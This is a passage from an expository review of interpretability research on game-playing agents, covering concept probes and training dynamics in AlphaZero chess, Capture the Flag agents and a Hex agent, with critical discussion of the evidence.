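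Under this explanation, the activations at block 10 already reflect what is about to happen to the queen, so a probe fitted to Stockfish's formula makes its largest errors in positions where the formula doesn't account for the next move. McGrath and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis. It fits the result for checkmate threats, but it rests on a dozen positions they selected for their extreme errors. A stronger test would use pairs of positions that differ in whether White can recapture, and check whether the probe's prediction shifts by about the value of a queen.

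### Which concepts the value output follows

A probe shows that a concept is decodable, which leaves open whether it has anything to do with the network's judgement of a position. McGrath and colleagues examined this by turning the regression around. Instead of predicting a concept from activations, they predicted the value output from a list of concepts:

$$\hat{v}(x) = \tanh\left(w^{\top}c(x) + b\right)$$

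Here $c(x)$ is the list of concept values for position $x$, $w$ holds one weight per concept, and tanh squeezes the sum into the value output's range of −1 to 1. The weights were chosen to make the average absolute error small over 100,000 positions, and the fit was repeated at successive checkpoints.

The first version used only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. If a pawn has a weight of 0.1 and a rook 0.5, a player who is a rook ahead and two pawns behind has a weighted sum of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the predicted value is tanh(0.3), or about 0.29. Dividing all the weights by the pawn's gives the usual scale, on which a pawn is worth 1 and the rook in this example is worth 5. In chess books, a knight or bishop is worth about 3 and a queen about 9. AlphaZero was given no piece values, yet by 128,000 training steps the weights had settled close to the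 conventional ones.

The second version used six of Stockfish's scores: material, imbalance, mobility, space, king safety and threats. McGrath and colleagues divided each score by its standard deviation to make the weights comparable. In the untrained network, no weight differed significantly from zero. The weights for material and space became significant first, at 2,000 training steps. Those for king safety, threats and mobility became significant only after 8,000 steps and stayed small until about 32,000, when the probe scores for many concepts also rose sharply.

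Imbalance had a small weight at 32,000 steps but soon lost it. This fits the probe results, since the probes could not decode imbalance from the last block, whose activations feed the value output. Together, the two methods suggest that a concept can be decodable in the middle of a network without directly influencing how the network evaluates positions.

Stockfish's scores are correlated with one another (pieces with more space usually have more mobility), so the regression that produces these weights must divide the credit between them. A concept could get a weight because it accompanies something else that the network computes. The date at which a weight becomes "significant" also depends on the number of measurements. McGrath and colleagues took three samples from each of three training runs, and with more runs they might have detected the small early weights for king safety at an earlier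 point in training. The order of the large changes, with material well ahead of king safety and mobility, depends less on the number of measurements than the dates of first detection do.

### How the openings changed

McGrath and colleagues first studied the network's play in the opening. They recorded its policy output, without tree search, in the starting position and after common first moves, and compared it with centuries of human games.

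For roughly the first 25,000 training steps, the policy output gave every legal move about the same probability. Over the next 30,000 or so, it came to be dominated by two moves that human players have long favoured, 1. e4 and 1. d4, which advance the pawn in front of White's king or queen by two squares. The switch to 1. e4 took only about 10,000 steps.

Black's replies to 1. e4 changed in the same period. Four of the 20 legal replies (1 … c5, c6, e5 and e6) are standard among strong players. The untrained network gave these four a combined probability of 20%, the same as an even spread over all 20 replies. Their share grew to 80% between 25,000 and 60,000 training steps. After 1. e4 e5, the policy output first gave more probability to both 2. d4 and 2. ♘f3, then quickly dropped 2. d4.

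People took another route. McGrath and colleagues measured how spread out the first-move probabilities were by their entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of move $i$. Equal probabilities for White's 20 legal first moves give $\log_2 20$, or 4.32 bits, and this is where AlphaZero began. After a million steps the average over the training runs was 2.86 bits, roughly as varied as an even choice among seven moves. Recorded human games from 1400 to 1800 have an entropy of only 0.33 bits, because nearly everyone opened with 1. e4. By the end of the twentieth century, top-level games had reached 1.87 bits. AlphaZero narrowed its options while human players widened theirs.

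The human and AlphaZero records are not fully comparable, because the human record mostly preserves the games of fairly strong players, whereas AlphaZero's begins with random moves. McGrath and colleagues also warn against reading much into the network's final preference for 1. d4, since self-play consists of quick games with randomness added to encourage exploration. Still, the contrast is evidence against the idea that there is one natural order in which to learn chess openings.

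### Kramnik's view of the games

Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007 and a co-author of the study, assessed how AlphaZero's play changed during training. Before seeing the study's other results, he studied games between versions saved after 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 steps of a single training run. Each version played 100 games against the next.

The 32,000-step version won all 100 games against its predecessor. Kramnik thought the difference was mainly in how they handled material. The 16,000-step version valued pieces only crudely and misjudged complicated positions, so it entered exchanges that left it with fewer pieces. The later version valued material well and used this advantage.

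In the next match, the 64,000-step version played the 32,000-step version and won 79 games, drew 20 and lost one. Kramnik thought the main difference was in how they handled king safety when the two sides had different kinds of advantage. The 32,000-step version overestimated its own attacks and underestimated its opponent's, including those that sacrificed material for long-term pressure. He added that the 64,000-step version seemed somewhat better at everything.

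The gap was smaller between the versions at 64,000 and 128,000 steps. McGrath and colleagues report 52 wins, 20 draws and eight losses for the later version, although these figures add up to 80 games instead of 100. Kramnik again saw the main difference in sharp, tactical play around the king. The later version was better at judging which attacks would succeed. It sometimes accepted a piece that its opponent had sacrificed to start an attack, defended accurately, and won with the extra material. He saw less difference in endgames and in positional play, where players manoeuvre slowly for small advantages.

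His account agrees well with the regression on the value output. In both, the main gain in material comes before about 32,000 steps, and king safety becomes more important afterward. Because he had not seen the regression, the agreement is some evidence for both. But material and attacks on the king decide most games between weak and improving players, so an expert watching almost any such series might have picked out the same two themes in the same order. Match scores can't rule this out, because a 100–0 result shows that one version is much stronger but not which skill made it stronger.

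### What repeated across training runs

A neural network starts with random parameters and learns from partly random games, so the point at which it acquires a concept in one run could be due to chance. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero several times from different random starting points. The regressions on the value output combine three runs and include error bars, and the order of concepts comes from this combined data. The researchers also produced the full set of what-when-where plots for a second run.

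Particular opening choices often differed between training runs. The clearest case is in the Ruy Lopez, which begins 1. e4 e5 2. ♘f3 ♘c6 3. ♗b5. Black has two main replies, 3 … a6 and 3 … ♘f6 (the Berlin defence), which many experts now consider equally good. Players long thought the Berlin slightly inferior, until Kramnik championed it at the highest level. The table gives the policy output's probability for each reply after a million training steps in each of four runs.

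| Training run | 3 … a6 | 3 … ♘f6 (Berlin defence) | 3 … ♗c5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 89.2% | 5.5% | 0.7% |
| Run 2 | 2.0% | 92.8% | 0.8% |
| Run 3 | 4.6% | 88.9% | 1.3% |
| Run 4 | 85.8% | 7.7% | 1.3% |

Two runs settled on one move and two on the other, and none split its probability close to evenly. This is probably because the policy output and the search reinforce each other during training, so when two moves are about equally good, a small early lead for one can grow.

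The split also limits what can be inferred about concepts from opening choices. A fully trained network can apparently prefer either move, so neither preference shows that it has learned a particular concept. The broad change from random moves to sensible ones is better evidence of chess knowledge. The timing of specific choices also varies. In one of the runs that chose the Berlin defence, the move became dominant only after about 100,000 steps, long after the network's most rapid gains in opening knowledge.

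### How precise the dates are

The training software saved a checkpoint every thousand steps, but McGrath and colleagues mostly date concepts to 2,000, 8,000, 32,000, 64,000 or 128,000 steps. Each of Kramnik's four versions had trained for twice as many steps as the one before. A concept that is absent at 16,000 steps and present at 32,000 could have appeared at any time in between, so a date of "around 32,000 steps" is approximate.

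The number of steps is also meaningful only relative to the training set-up. Every thousand steps, the latest network began generating the self-play games, and each step drew its positions from the most recent million games. If the agent had played more games per step, or searched more deeply in each game, the network would have learned from different data, and the same concepts might have appeared at different step counts. The order of events is more likely than the step counts to carry over to another set-up, but runs that differ only in their random starting point don't test this.

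The claim that some knowledge arrives suddenly has a similar weakness. McGrath and colleagues point out that AlphaZero adopted 1. e4 in 1% of its training time, and they compare such bursts to the abrupt changes that other researchers have seen in large language models. But that percentage depends on the length of the training run, which they describe as arbitrary. If they had stopped after 100,000 steps, the same change would have taken up 10% of training. It is safer to say that the change was fast compared with the hundreds of thousands of steps during which the network kept refining its openings.

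### Whether concepts and play changed together

McGrath and colleagues propose that AlphaZero first learns what the pieces are worth, then acquires basic opening knowledge in a short burst, and then refines that knowledge over hundreds of thousands of training steps. They suggest that the burst came when the network had the concepts it needed to recognise a good opening.

There is fairly good evidence that AlphaZero's network learned about material before it learned openings. Material already had a detectable weight in the value output at 2,000 training steps, and McGrath and colleagues place most of the learning about it between 10,000 and 30,000 steps. The policy output hardly favoured any opening move before 25,000 steps. The two periods overlap a little, but material clearly began to affect the network's evaluations before its opening preferences changed.

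It is unclear whether the other concepts or the openings changed first. Probe scores for many of these concepts rose at about 32,000 steps, as did the weights of mobility, king safety and threats in the value output. The openings changed between 25,000 and 60,000 steps. McGrath and colleagues are not entirely consistent about the timing of mobility, the concept that matters most for their explanation. They write in one passage that its weight grows substantially only from 32,000 steps, and in another that the network takes it up gradually between 10,000 and 30,000, early enough to prepare for the openings. These dates are too coarse to show more than that the concepts and the openings changed at about the same time.

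The measurements also come from different kinds of position. Each probe score is an average over 30,000 positions from all stages of human games, while the opening results come from the starting position and a few that follow it. The network might represent mobility well in the opening before it does elsewhere, and the average would hide this. Search also complicates the comparison, because the full agent may have begun to prefer 1. e4 before the network did on its own.

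The chess study lacks a behavioural test for each concept. If learning about king safety improved AlphaZero's play, its success in positions that depend on king safety should rise when the probe score does, and rise more than its success in other positions. Kramnik's remarks come closest to such a test, but he compared four versions from one run. Lovering and colleagues paired each probe in Hex with positions that require the same concept, so probe scores can be compared with play much more directly.

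McGrath and colleagues say that methods like theirs show correlation, not causation. They chose not to model the causes because that would have meant assuming a causal structure that might not match how the network actually works. Without such a model or an intervention, a common cause is hard to exclude. As AlphaZero improved, its self-play games became better training data for all aspects of play at once. This alone could make the concept scores and the openings change in the same few tens of thousands of steps, even if neither affected the other.

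## What did Capture the Flag agents come to represent?

AlphaZero's input contains the whole chess position, so its network doesn't need memory to know where the pieces are. An agent in the video game Capture the Flag sees only what is in front of it, so if a probe can detect something out of sight or from a moment ago, the agent has usually had to remember or infer it. Jaderberg and colleagues probed such agents in 2018, three years before the chess preprint, and also recorded how the agents' behaviour changed during training.

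### The game and the agents

Two teams compete on a map where each has a base. A player scores a capture by picking up the flag in the opposing base, carrying it home and touching their own team's flag, which must be there at the time. Players can also tag opponents, who then return to their own base after a delay. A tagged flag carrier drops the flag, which is then stray until someone touches it. If a player from the flag's own team touches it, it returns to its base immediately, but an opponent can pick it up and keep carrying it. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

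Jaderberg and colleagues used a modified version of Quake III Arena in which the map changes at random from game to game, so an agent can't memorise where the bases are. Some maps are indoor mazes and others are hilly landscapes. Fifteen times a second, the agent receives an 84-by-84-pixel image of its own view and responds with one of 540 combinations of turning, moving, jumping and tagging.

Because one picture shows so little, the network is recurrent, meaning it passes a list of activations from each step to the next. The main agent, FTW ("For The Win"), has two recurrent parts. One updates its activations at every step and the other only once every 5 to 20 steps, a design meant to encourage the use of memory. The probes take both lists together as input.

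Thirty FTW agents trained by playing about 450,000 two-against-two games with and against one another. The result of a game gave too little feedback to learn from, so the agents also received rewards for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. Each agent had its own weights for these rewards. When one agent did worse than another, the training software could replace its parameters and reward weights with the better agent's, then change the reward weights slightly.

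### Forty questions at five moments

The concepts came from 40 yes/no questions about the state of the game, such as whether the agent has the flag. Jaderberg and colleagues asked each question about five moments, from 20 frames before the present to 20 frames after it, which makes 200 concepts. They took the true answers from the game engine.

They describe these moments as ranging from the distant past to the future, but the range is short. Twenty frames last about 1.3 seconds at 15 steps a second, or a third of a second if the count refers to the game's own 60 frames a second. An agent running through the doorway of the opposing base will soon be inside it, whatever its plans are. A probe could predict that from the agent's position and direction, so a good score on a concept about the future is weak evidence of planning.

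For each concept, Jaderberg and colleagues fitted a linear probe to 4.5 million moments of play, the number one player experiences in 1,000 games. They balanced the fit so that rare answers counted as much as common ones, and scored the probes by AUROC. They divided the games into three groups, fitted each probe on two and scored it on the third, then rotated the groups. Keeping each game within one group matters much more here than in chess, because consecutive moments are a fifteenth of a second apart and look almost identical.

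Jaderberg and colleagues repeated the procedure at several points in training. They also probed an untrained FTW agent as a control, and a weaker baseline agent trained by self-play. They report no probe on the raw pixels, though one would have been a useful control for the flag concepts. The game displays flag status on the player's screen, so a probe for one of these concepts may depend on little more than the network's response to an icon.

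### What was decodable, and in what order

The published text gives figures for one concept, "both flags are stray". The probe's AUROC was 0.91 for the FTW agent and 0.70 for the self-play baseline, compared with 0.50 for random guessing. Jaderberg and colleagues cite this as an example of how well the agent encodes features related to the past.

The FTW agent's advantage is harder to explain because the baseline differed from it in several ways. The baseline trained against copies of itself instead of a population, had fixed reward weights, and had a single recurrent network with no slow part. Its probe could therefore use only one network's activations. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap, so the comparison doesn't show that the two-speed memory produced it.

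To track learning over time, Jaderberg and colleagues plot the "percentage of game knowledge" that is linearly decodable. This is a rescaled AUROC averaged over the 200 concepts, not the share of concepts that the agent has learned. An average of 50% could mean that half the concepts have perfect scores and the rest are at chance, or that every concept has a middling score.

During training, probes first detected knowledge about the agent's own base, then about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later about tagging and the teammate's situation. Jaderberg and colleagues call this a spontaneous emergence of concepts because they never trained the agents to answer the questions used in the probing.

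Some of the questions used to probe the Capture the Flag agents were closely related to the events the agents were rewarded for. Picking up a flag and tagging an opponent each earned a separate reward, and the researchers chose which events started with positive weights and which with negative ones. The network also had a side task of predicting rewards, which directly encouraged it to track the events that produced them. AlphaZero's only reward was the result of the game, so its human-like chess concepts are stronger evidence that a network can find such concepts unaided.

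The rewards may also help explain the order in which the agents learned these concepts. Early in training, the FTW agents put a large weight on picking up the opponents' flag. That weight later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opposing capture both doubled. The agents learned about flag pickup before tagging, as we would expect if a network learns first about whatever earns the most reward.

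Agents may have learned to represent their own base before the opponent's simply because they saw more of it early in training. On the indoor maps, the red team's base is red and the blue team's is blue. Players start in their own base and return to it whenever an opponent tags them out, but they have to play fairly well to reach the other one. A different map design might have produced a different order.

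Checkpoints are also harder to compare than in the chess study, where every network received the same fixed positions. A recurrent network's activations depend on everything the agent has seen in the game so far, so the natural way to collect them is to let the agent play. If Jaderberg and colleagues did this at each checkpoint, the situations changed along with the network, and a weak early agent would have given few examples of carrying a flag home, for instance. Because training also involved copying between agents, an agent at 200,000 games may descend from a different member of the population than the agent in the same slot at 45,000.

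### From many neurons to one

A linear probe combines all the activations it receives, but Jaderberg and colleagues also tested whether a single activation, which they call a neuron, could predict a concept by itself. For each concept, they searched for the neuron and cut-off value that best separated "yes" from "no" in 100 games against the scripted opponents that come with Quake. They called the neuron distinctly selective if this rule was more than 97% accurate.

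The trained FTW agent had four such neurons and the self-play baseline had two. One of the FTW neurons responded when the agent's teammate was holding the opposing flag, and another when an opponent had taken the agent's own flag. Jaderberg and colleagues write that the teammate neuron was active "if and only if" the teammate had the flag. Their criterion is a little looser, since it allows a 3% error rate, or nine seconds of a five-minute game. Measuring plain accuracy also makes the criterion easier to meet for rare states, as the Sokoban example showed, but teammates presumably carry flags too often for that to explain the teammate neuron.

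The agent had already acquired this knowledge after about 45,000 games, but in a form spread over many neurons. By about 200,000 games, a single neuron represented it. A linear probe could do equally well at both points because it can add up many weak signals as easily as it can read one strong one. Saphra and Lopez raised the same problem with language networks, where a representation can change without affecting the probe score. Searching for single neurons at each checkpoint revealed a change that the probe alone could have missed.

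Why the knowledge became concentrated in a single neuron is unclear. Later layers can read one neuron with a single weight, which might make the information easier to act on. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), an account published alongside the journal version, shows the FTW agents overtaking average human players at around 100,000 games and strong ones at around 180,000. The single neuron appeared at about the time the agents passed strong humans, but so much else improved during those games that the timing doesn't show a connection between the two.

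Jaderberg and colleagues also measured how strongly some neurons' activations would respond to small changes in each pixel on the screen. In one example, a neuron that encoded whether an opponent was holding a flag was first sensitive to the pixels showing the flag carrier, then, two steps later, to both opponents. After the carrier had lost the flag and the flag was back at base, the neuron was sensitive to the information displayed on the screen. It apparently drew on both the scene and the display, so it was more than an icon detector. However, this example is a single episode, and the method doesn't show what the neuron itself affects.

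### Behaviours found without labels

Jaderberg and colleagues studied the agents' behaviour separately from the probes. They cut recorded games into two-second clips and described each step of a clip with 56 yes/no facts, such as which room the agent was in and whether it could see its teammate. One neural network learned to compress a clip into 128 numbers, and another learned to reconstruct the clip from them. A clustering algorithm then sorted the compressed clips into 32 groups. The researchers did not specify which behaviours to look for, but many of the groups matched tactics that human players would recognise.

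Three of these behaviours developed differently during training. Base camping, or waiting in the opponents' base for their flag to reappear, emerged early. Following a teammate became very common midway through training and then mostly disappeared. Defence of the home base became common again towards the end, when the agents' penalty for opposing captures had also grown. The 2019 account suggests that following declined because the agents learned to cooperate in more complementary ways. For example, two players who split up can attack and defend at the same time.

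The agents seem to have kept at least some of their knowledge about teammates even as they followed teammates less. Jaderberg and colleagues list the neuron for a flag-carrying teammate among those found in trained agents. They don't discuss whether the other teammate concepts remained decodable.

An agent that stops following its teammate may still use its knowledge of where the teammate is, because it needs that knowledge to stay away from the teammate's position. The same concept can support following in the middle of training and dividing the work at the end, so the frequency of one behaviour is a poor guide to whether an agent still has, or still uses, the knowledge behind it.

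Agents knew that a teammate had the flag by 45,000 games, and following teammates peaked around the middle of a 450,000-game run. This gap doesn't show that the knowledge came well before the skill, because an agent can follow a teammate it can see without knowing anything about flags. It may also ignore a flag carrier it knows about because another action earns more reward. To measure a lead time, researchers need a behaviour that requires the concept.

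### Knowledge without matched tests

Jaderberg and colleagues did not pair their concepts with behavioural tests of this kind. The closest they came was having two copies of the same agent fetch flags on unfamiliar maps without opponents. FTW agents averaged 37 flags per match, while self-play baseline agents averaged 9. The result shows that FTW agents navigate and cooperate far better, but it does not separate memory for the map, efficient movement and awareness of the teammate. A test of the teammate concept might let the agent see its teammate pick up the flag and then hide the teammate behind a wall. If the agent then acted differently from how it acts when the hidden teammate has no flag, that would show it remembered the pickup.

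The FTW agent's separate memory, which it can write to and read from, provides better evidence that the agent uses stored information. Jaderberg and colleagues recorded which entries it read. In one example, an agent exploring a new map first recalled its own path. Later in the same game, in almost the same situation, it recalled entering the opponents' base. Across 1,000 maps, fully trained agents tended to read entries written near their own base and just outside the opposing one. An entry that the agent reads goes into the network's next calculation, whereas the network might not use a decodable concept at all. Still, these records don't show that the agent would have moved differently without the entry.

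An intervention on the agents' activations could settle that. Jaderberg and colleagues altered the agents' actions, by discarding some of their successful tags, but did not change their activations. Cutting tagging accuracy from 80% to 40% lowered the agents' chance of beating a team of scripted opponents from 100% to 90%, which measures how much accurate tagging contributes to winning. The researchers could also have held the teammate neuron at its "yes" level while the teammate did not have the flag, and watched whether the agent began to escort the teammate or stopped heading for the flag.

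The choice of concepts also limits the study. People who knew the game wrote the 40 questions, so the probes could find only knowledge those people expected to matter. The clustering was less restricted and picked out base camping without a question about it. But people also chose the 56 facts used to describe each clip, which cover rooms, distances, flags, tags and who is visible. If an agent had learned to use the slope of a hill for cover, neither the probes nor the clusters could have shown it.

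## In Hex, does the skill or the probe signal come first?

The Capture the Flag study had no behavioural tests matched to its concepts. Lovering and colleagues built such tests for Hex, using an AlphaZero-style agent that plays on a 9-by-9 board. For each of nine concepts, they ran both a probe and a behavioural test on 21 checkpoints from the agent's training. For most of the concepts, the agent began to pass more tests before the probes became more accurate. But the agent used tree search in those tests, while the probes were applied only to its network, so the results don't show whether the skill or the probe signal came first inside the network.

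### The game and its patterns

Two players take turns filling empty cells. Black tries to build a chain from the top of the board to the bottom, and White tries to build one from left to right. Pieces never move or leave the board, and no game can end in a draw. Black, who moves first, wins with perfect play.

A player who adds one touching piece at a time is easy to block, so good players leave gaps that they can always close. The simplest such pattern is the bridge, shown here on a 3-by-3 board where B and W mark pieces and the other cells are empty:

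```
a1    B     c1
   a2    b2    W
      B     b3    c3
```

Each row sits half a cell to the right of the row above it, so both black pieces touch both a2 and b2. If White plays one of these cells, Black can play the other and complete a chain from top to bottom, so the black pieces are effectively connected. Black must reply right away, though, because taking the second cell would complete the middle row and win the game for White.

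Lovering and colleagues call a pattern like this a template. Three of their other concepts, the crescent, the trapezoid and the span, are larger templates that also let a player join pieces whatever the opponent does. The edge concept guarantees a connection from one piece to a side of the board. Two more concepts involve ladders, in which one player keeps threatening to break through and the other has to block each time. In a bottleneck, the defender keeps blocking and eventually wins, because the blocking pieces form a chain. In an escape, the attacker already has a piece in the ladder's path and breaks through.

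The remaining two concepts identify cells where a move wastes a turn. A dead cell is an empty cell that cannot affect the result, whoever fills it. For example, an empty cell is dead if black pieces occupy four consecutive cells of the six around it. Those four pieces are already connected, so Black gains nothing by filling the cell. The other two surrounding cells also touch each other, so any white chain that ran through the empty cell could go around it instead. A captured cell is one that a player can make dead in reply if the opponent plays there.

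### The probes and the shuffled boards

Jones had trained the agent for an earlier study of how playing strength depends on computing power and board size. Its network has eight layers of 512 neurons, and its search builds a tree of 64 positions before each move. Playing Black, it won 92% of its games against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of up to this size. Black can always win with perfect play, so the agent lost the other 8% through its own mistakes.

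Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards for each concept, whereas the chess study took its positions from human games. They placed the template somewhere on an empty board and added random opposing pieces. For the boards without the concept, they kept the number of pieces the same but scattered the template's pieces at random. A probe therefore can't succeed by counting pieces, as it might with the bishop pair in chess. However, many of these boards would never come up in a real game.

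Some concepts came in two versions. In the short-term version, the template connects to both of the player's edges, so using it wins the game at once. In the long-term version, the template stands alone on the board, so using it helps the player but doesn't immediately win the game.

Lovering and colleagues built a control by assigning every cell a random new location and moving the pieces on every board to match. A shuffled board holds the same information as the original, but its pieces no longer form a pattern that matters in Hex. They ran the network on the shuffled boards and trained new probes to predict the original labels from its activations. Selectivity is the probe accuracy on normal boards minus the accuracy on shuffled ones. The control measures how accurate a probe can be without the network's knowledge of Hex, because the shuffled boards still contain a regular pattern for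 the probe to learn, unlike the random numbers used as a control in chess.

Under this control, selectivity should start near zero. A linear probe on the raw board should do equally well with and without shuffling, because the shuffle only changes which weight belongs to which cell. The same should hold on average for a probe on an untrained network of this design, whose first layer connects every cell to every neuron and treats no two cells as neighbours. Selectivity can then rise during training because the network gets better at encoding the template, or because it gets worse at preserving information about shuffled boards, which are unlike the boards it was trained on.

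In the fully trained network, probes beat the control for both short-term and long-term concepts, with a somewhat larger margin for the short-term ones. Selectivity was low for the two ladder concepts because probes could detect them even on shuffled boards. Lovering and colleagues suggest this is because ladders run along the edges, which leaves fewer possible arrangements to learn.

### Positions with one way to win

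Each behavioural test for the seven positive concepts works like the 3-by-3 position above. Lovering and colleagues placed a template on the board and connected it to the player's edges. They gave the opponent a chain that reached up to the template from both sides, and added the fewest random pieces needed to make the position legal. The opponent attacks the template, and the agent wins if it finds the expected replies and loses if it doesn't. Each concept had 100 such positions. The researchers recorded the policy output's top move without search and the move the agent chose after a search.

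The tests include a threat of losing because the agent has no other reason to win quickly. Its training rewards a win equally whether it comes now or ten moves later. The supplement by Lovering and colleagues shows a board on which Black can win immediately. In most of 100 searches, the agent put more probability on a different move, which formed a new bridge and won a turn later. An agent that ignores a bridge on such a board may therefore still understand it. When the researchers removed the threat by taking the opponent's chain out of the tests, the agent passed fewer of them, which they attribute to its taking longer routes to the same win.

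### What improved first

The agent's test results began to improve about halfway through training, first with search and later for the policy output alone. By the end, the agent could use all seven positive concepts to win.

To compare the tests with the probes, Lovering and colleagues counted learning as starting at the first checkpoint where a score was 5% above its baseline. By this measure, the tests improved before the probes did, and the difference was clearest for the bridge and the other interior templates. The ladder concepts were an exception because they were so easy to probe for. Both kinds of score levelled off near the end of training.

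Lovering and colleagues conclude that search discovers a concept first and the network learns it later. If the search tries the reply that saves an attacked bridge, it reaches a finished game, where the rules of Hex determine the result without the value output. The search then returns to that reply repeatedly, and the policy output learns to imitate it, as in chess. To predict such replies on many different boards, the network has to pick out the pattern they share, and a probe can then find it.

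For most of the concepts, the data count against the probe signal coming before the skill. Lovering and colleagues note that this order was possible, because the value output might have learned that players with bridges tend to win, and a probe might have detected this before the search used it.

The word "discovers" needs a qualification, though. Tree search follows a fixed procedure and carries nothing over from one game to the next. If the agent with search passes more tests at 60% of training than at 10%, the network must have improved in some way that helped the search and that the probes did not pick up. A search of 64 positions can't look far into several dozen possible replies, so it relies on the policy output to choose which ones to try. The network could therefore help the search without representing a bridge. Its policy could stop favouring bad moves, which would leave more of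 the search for good ones, or its value output could become more accurate on lost positions.

### A signal before the skill

Lovering and colleagues did find a sign of earlier improvement. For each test, they compared the score of the correct move with the scores of all the moves available:

$$z = \frac{s_{\text{correct}} - \bar{s}}{\sigma_s}$$

Here $s_{\text{correct}}$ is the score that the search gives the correct move, $\bar{s}$ is the average score over all moves, and $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation of the scores. The share of tests with $z$ above 1 began to rise before the agent started passing more tests. For the bridge, this early progress became a usable skill only about 60% of the way through training. Lovering and colleagues call the information the agent had before then "pre-conceptual".

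This measure is much more lenient than the test itself. If the scores follow a bell curve, about one move in six has a $z$ above 1, or about ten moves on a board with 60 empty cells. A correct move ranked tenth would therefore count as progress, although the agent would never play it. A correct move ranked first would nearly always count, so the measure could hardly have risen later than the pass rate. Its early rise shows that the agent's preference for the correct move grew gradually, but it is weaker evidence that some distinct kind of knowledge came before the concept.

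The layout of the board may be one example of such knowledge. This network isn't given information about which cells are neighbours, and it could hardly recognise a bridge without it. Lovering and colleagues looked for the layout in the first layer, where each cell has its own list of weights. For every pair of cells, they multiplied the two lists entry by entry and added up the products. A high total means the network treats the two cells alike. By the 15th of 20 checkpoints, the highest totals belonged almost entirely to cells that really are neighbours.

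The match with the true layout first improved about halfway through training, after the first gains on the behavioural tests. So the agent did not learn the board before the templates. This order is plausible because the search uses the rules of the game and can detect a complete chain even if the network can't. The method also examines only the first layer, so it may have missed parts of the layout that the network encoded in another form.

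### How far the order can be trusted

The behavioural tests include search and the probes don't, so the fair comparison is between the probes and what the network does alone. Lovering and colleagues report that the policy output improved later than the search, but the timing they compare with the probes comes from the agent's behaviour with search. Whether the policy output improved before or after the probes is still open. The order matters because a network that passes a test without search must have worked out the reply itself. If the policy output started to pass before the probes improved, the probes were missing something that the network already used.

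The boards also differ, since a probe has to recognise a template, whereas in a test the opponent has already attacked it. This seems to matter less. In the supplement, Lovering and colleagues describe boards that varied in whether the opponent had intruded on the template, which player owned it and whose turn it was. Only connecting the template to the edges significantly changed the results.

A more serious problem is that in every positive test, the opponent is about to complete a winning chain and the agent has to interrupt it. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge this. In the 3-by-3 example, Black could find the right reply by noticing that White is one cell away from winning, without knowing anything about bridges. They answer that the agent's pass rates differed between concepts, so the individual templates must have mattered. But they also describe the rates as similar, and the differences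 may arise only because some templates make the threat harder to see.

If the tests mostly measure blocking, an early improvement in them shows when the agent learned to stop an immediate loss. That would also explain why Lovering and colleagues found no clear order among the concepts, with results on simple and complicated templates improving at about the same time. One could check this by adding positions in which the opponent threatens to win through a gap that isn't part of any template. If the agent learned to block those just as early, passing a bridge test would be weak evidence that it had learned about bridges.

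The dates are coarse because the checkpoints are about 5% of training apart, so a gap of one checkpoint could be much shorter than that or nearly twice as long. The 5% threshold is also a choice, and it may not mean the same thing for a probe, which can get many boards right by guessing, as for a test that an untrained agent mostly fails. Lovering and colleagues repeated each measurement with three random seeds, which varied the boards and the probes, but the agent came from a single training run.

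They partly made up for this by analysing three more of Jones's agents, whose networks had two, four and eight layers. The eight-layer network was half as wide as the main agent's, which also had eight layers, and won only 77% of its games as Black against MoHex. The other two matched the main agent's 92%. In all four agents, the policy output and the search passed more of the positive tests as training went on. Because the agents all learned the same game by the same method, they can't show whether search would also lead in an agent that searches more deeply or learns in another way.

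In every agent, general playing strength rose along with the concept scores. As in the chess study, the two may share a common cause, since better play produces better training games. Lovering and colleagues did not change the network's activations, and they say they have not shown that an agent fails to use a concept on a board because it fails to recognise it there. A simple first step would be to run the probe on the test positions. If the agent failed mainly on the boards where the probe also missed the template, that would link the two failures board by board, which can't be done from the averages. An intervention could then test whether erasing the bridge from the activations makes the policy output miss the reply.

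### Where the network holds each concept

Probes detected short-term concepts best in the final layers, and long-term concepts best in the middle layers by the end of training. The smaller two- and four-layer networks showed the same pattern. Lovering and colleagues see a similar pattern in the chess plots of McGrath and colleagues, where probes detected check best in later layers and material imbalance best in earlier ones. The chess study was not designed to compare the two kinds of concept, however.

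Lovering and colleagues offer two explanations but don't test them. One is that recognising that a template wins the game requires information from the whole board, which may take more layers to assemble. The other is that short-term concepts bear directly on the next move, so it would make sense for the network to represent them close to its outputs.

The way the boards were built suggests a third explanation. On a short-term board that contains the template, the player is about to win, while the scattered pieces on the matching board form no winning chain. A probe could tell the two apart by detecting which player is winning, which the last layers compute for the value output. The high scores in those layers might then have little to do with bridges or crescents. A researcher could test this by comparing boards on which the player wins through a bridge with boards on which the player wins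 just as surely through some other pattern.

### Why the agent keeps playing useless moves

The tests for dead and captured cells have no winning reply. The agent plays both sides from the given position to the end of the game, and it passes if it never fills the dead or captured cell. It improved during training but still failed about a quarter of these tests when fully trained. Probes for the two concepts were also less successful than most other probes.

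Lovering and colleagues think the agent may not avoid wasted moves when they don't change the result. Their supplement describes a game in which Black had three bridges and could not lose. Six of the available moves would have brought the end closer, but the agent sometimes played a different move that achieved almost nothing. When the researchers let it finish the game 100 times, it took more moves than necessary in 49. The search valued nearly all of Black's options at more than 0.98, where 1 is a certain win, so it had almost no basis for choosing a useful move over a useless one. The same applies to the losing side, since all of its moves look equally hopeless.

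*Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (Chen, Deng and Paullada, 2026) cites the Hex agent as a case in which a network encodes information about irrelevant cells and the agent plays there anyway. The description is accurate but is weak evidence that the agent cannot apply what the network encodes. In the dead-cell tests, unlike the positive tests, the agent is not penalized for a mistake. A stricter test would place the dead cell in a close race, where a player who wastes a single turn loses. If the agent still filled the cell, it would be failing to use the concept when it mattered.

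## Can a probe find planning in an agent with no built-in planner?

The chess and Hex agents look ahead because programmers gave them tree search. Some agents with no search procedure also play as if they looked ahead. Bush and colleagues probed one such agent, which plays the puzzle game Sokoban, for the routes it was about to take. They then used the probes' weights to change those routes. The chess, Capture the Flag and Hex studies did not include this kind of experiment.

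### The puzzle and the network

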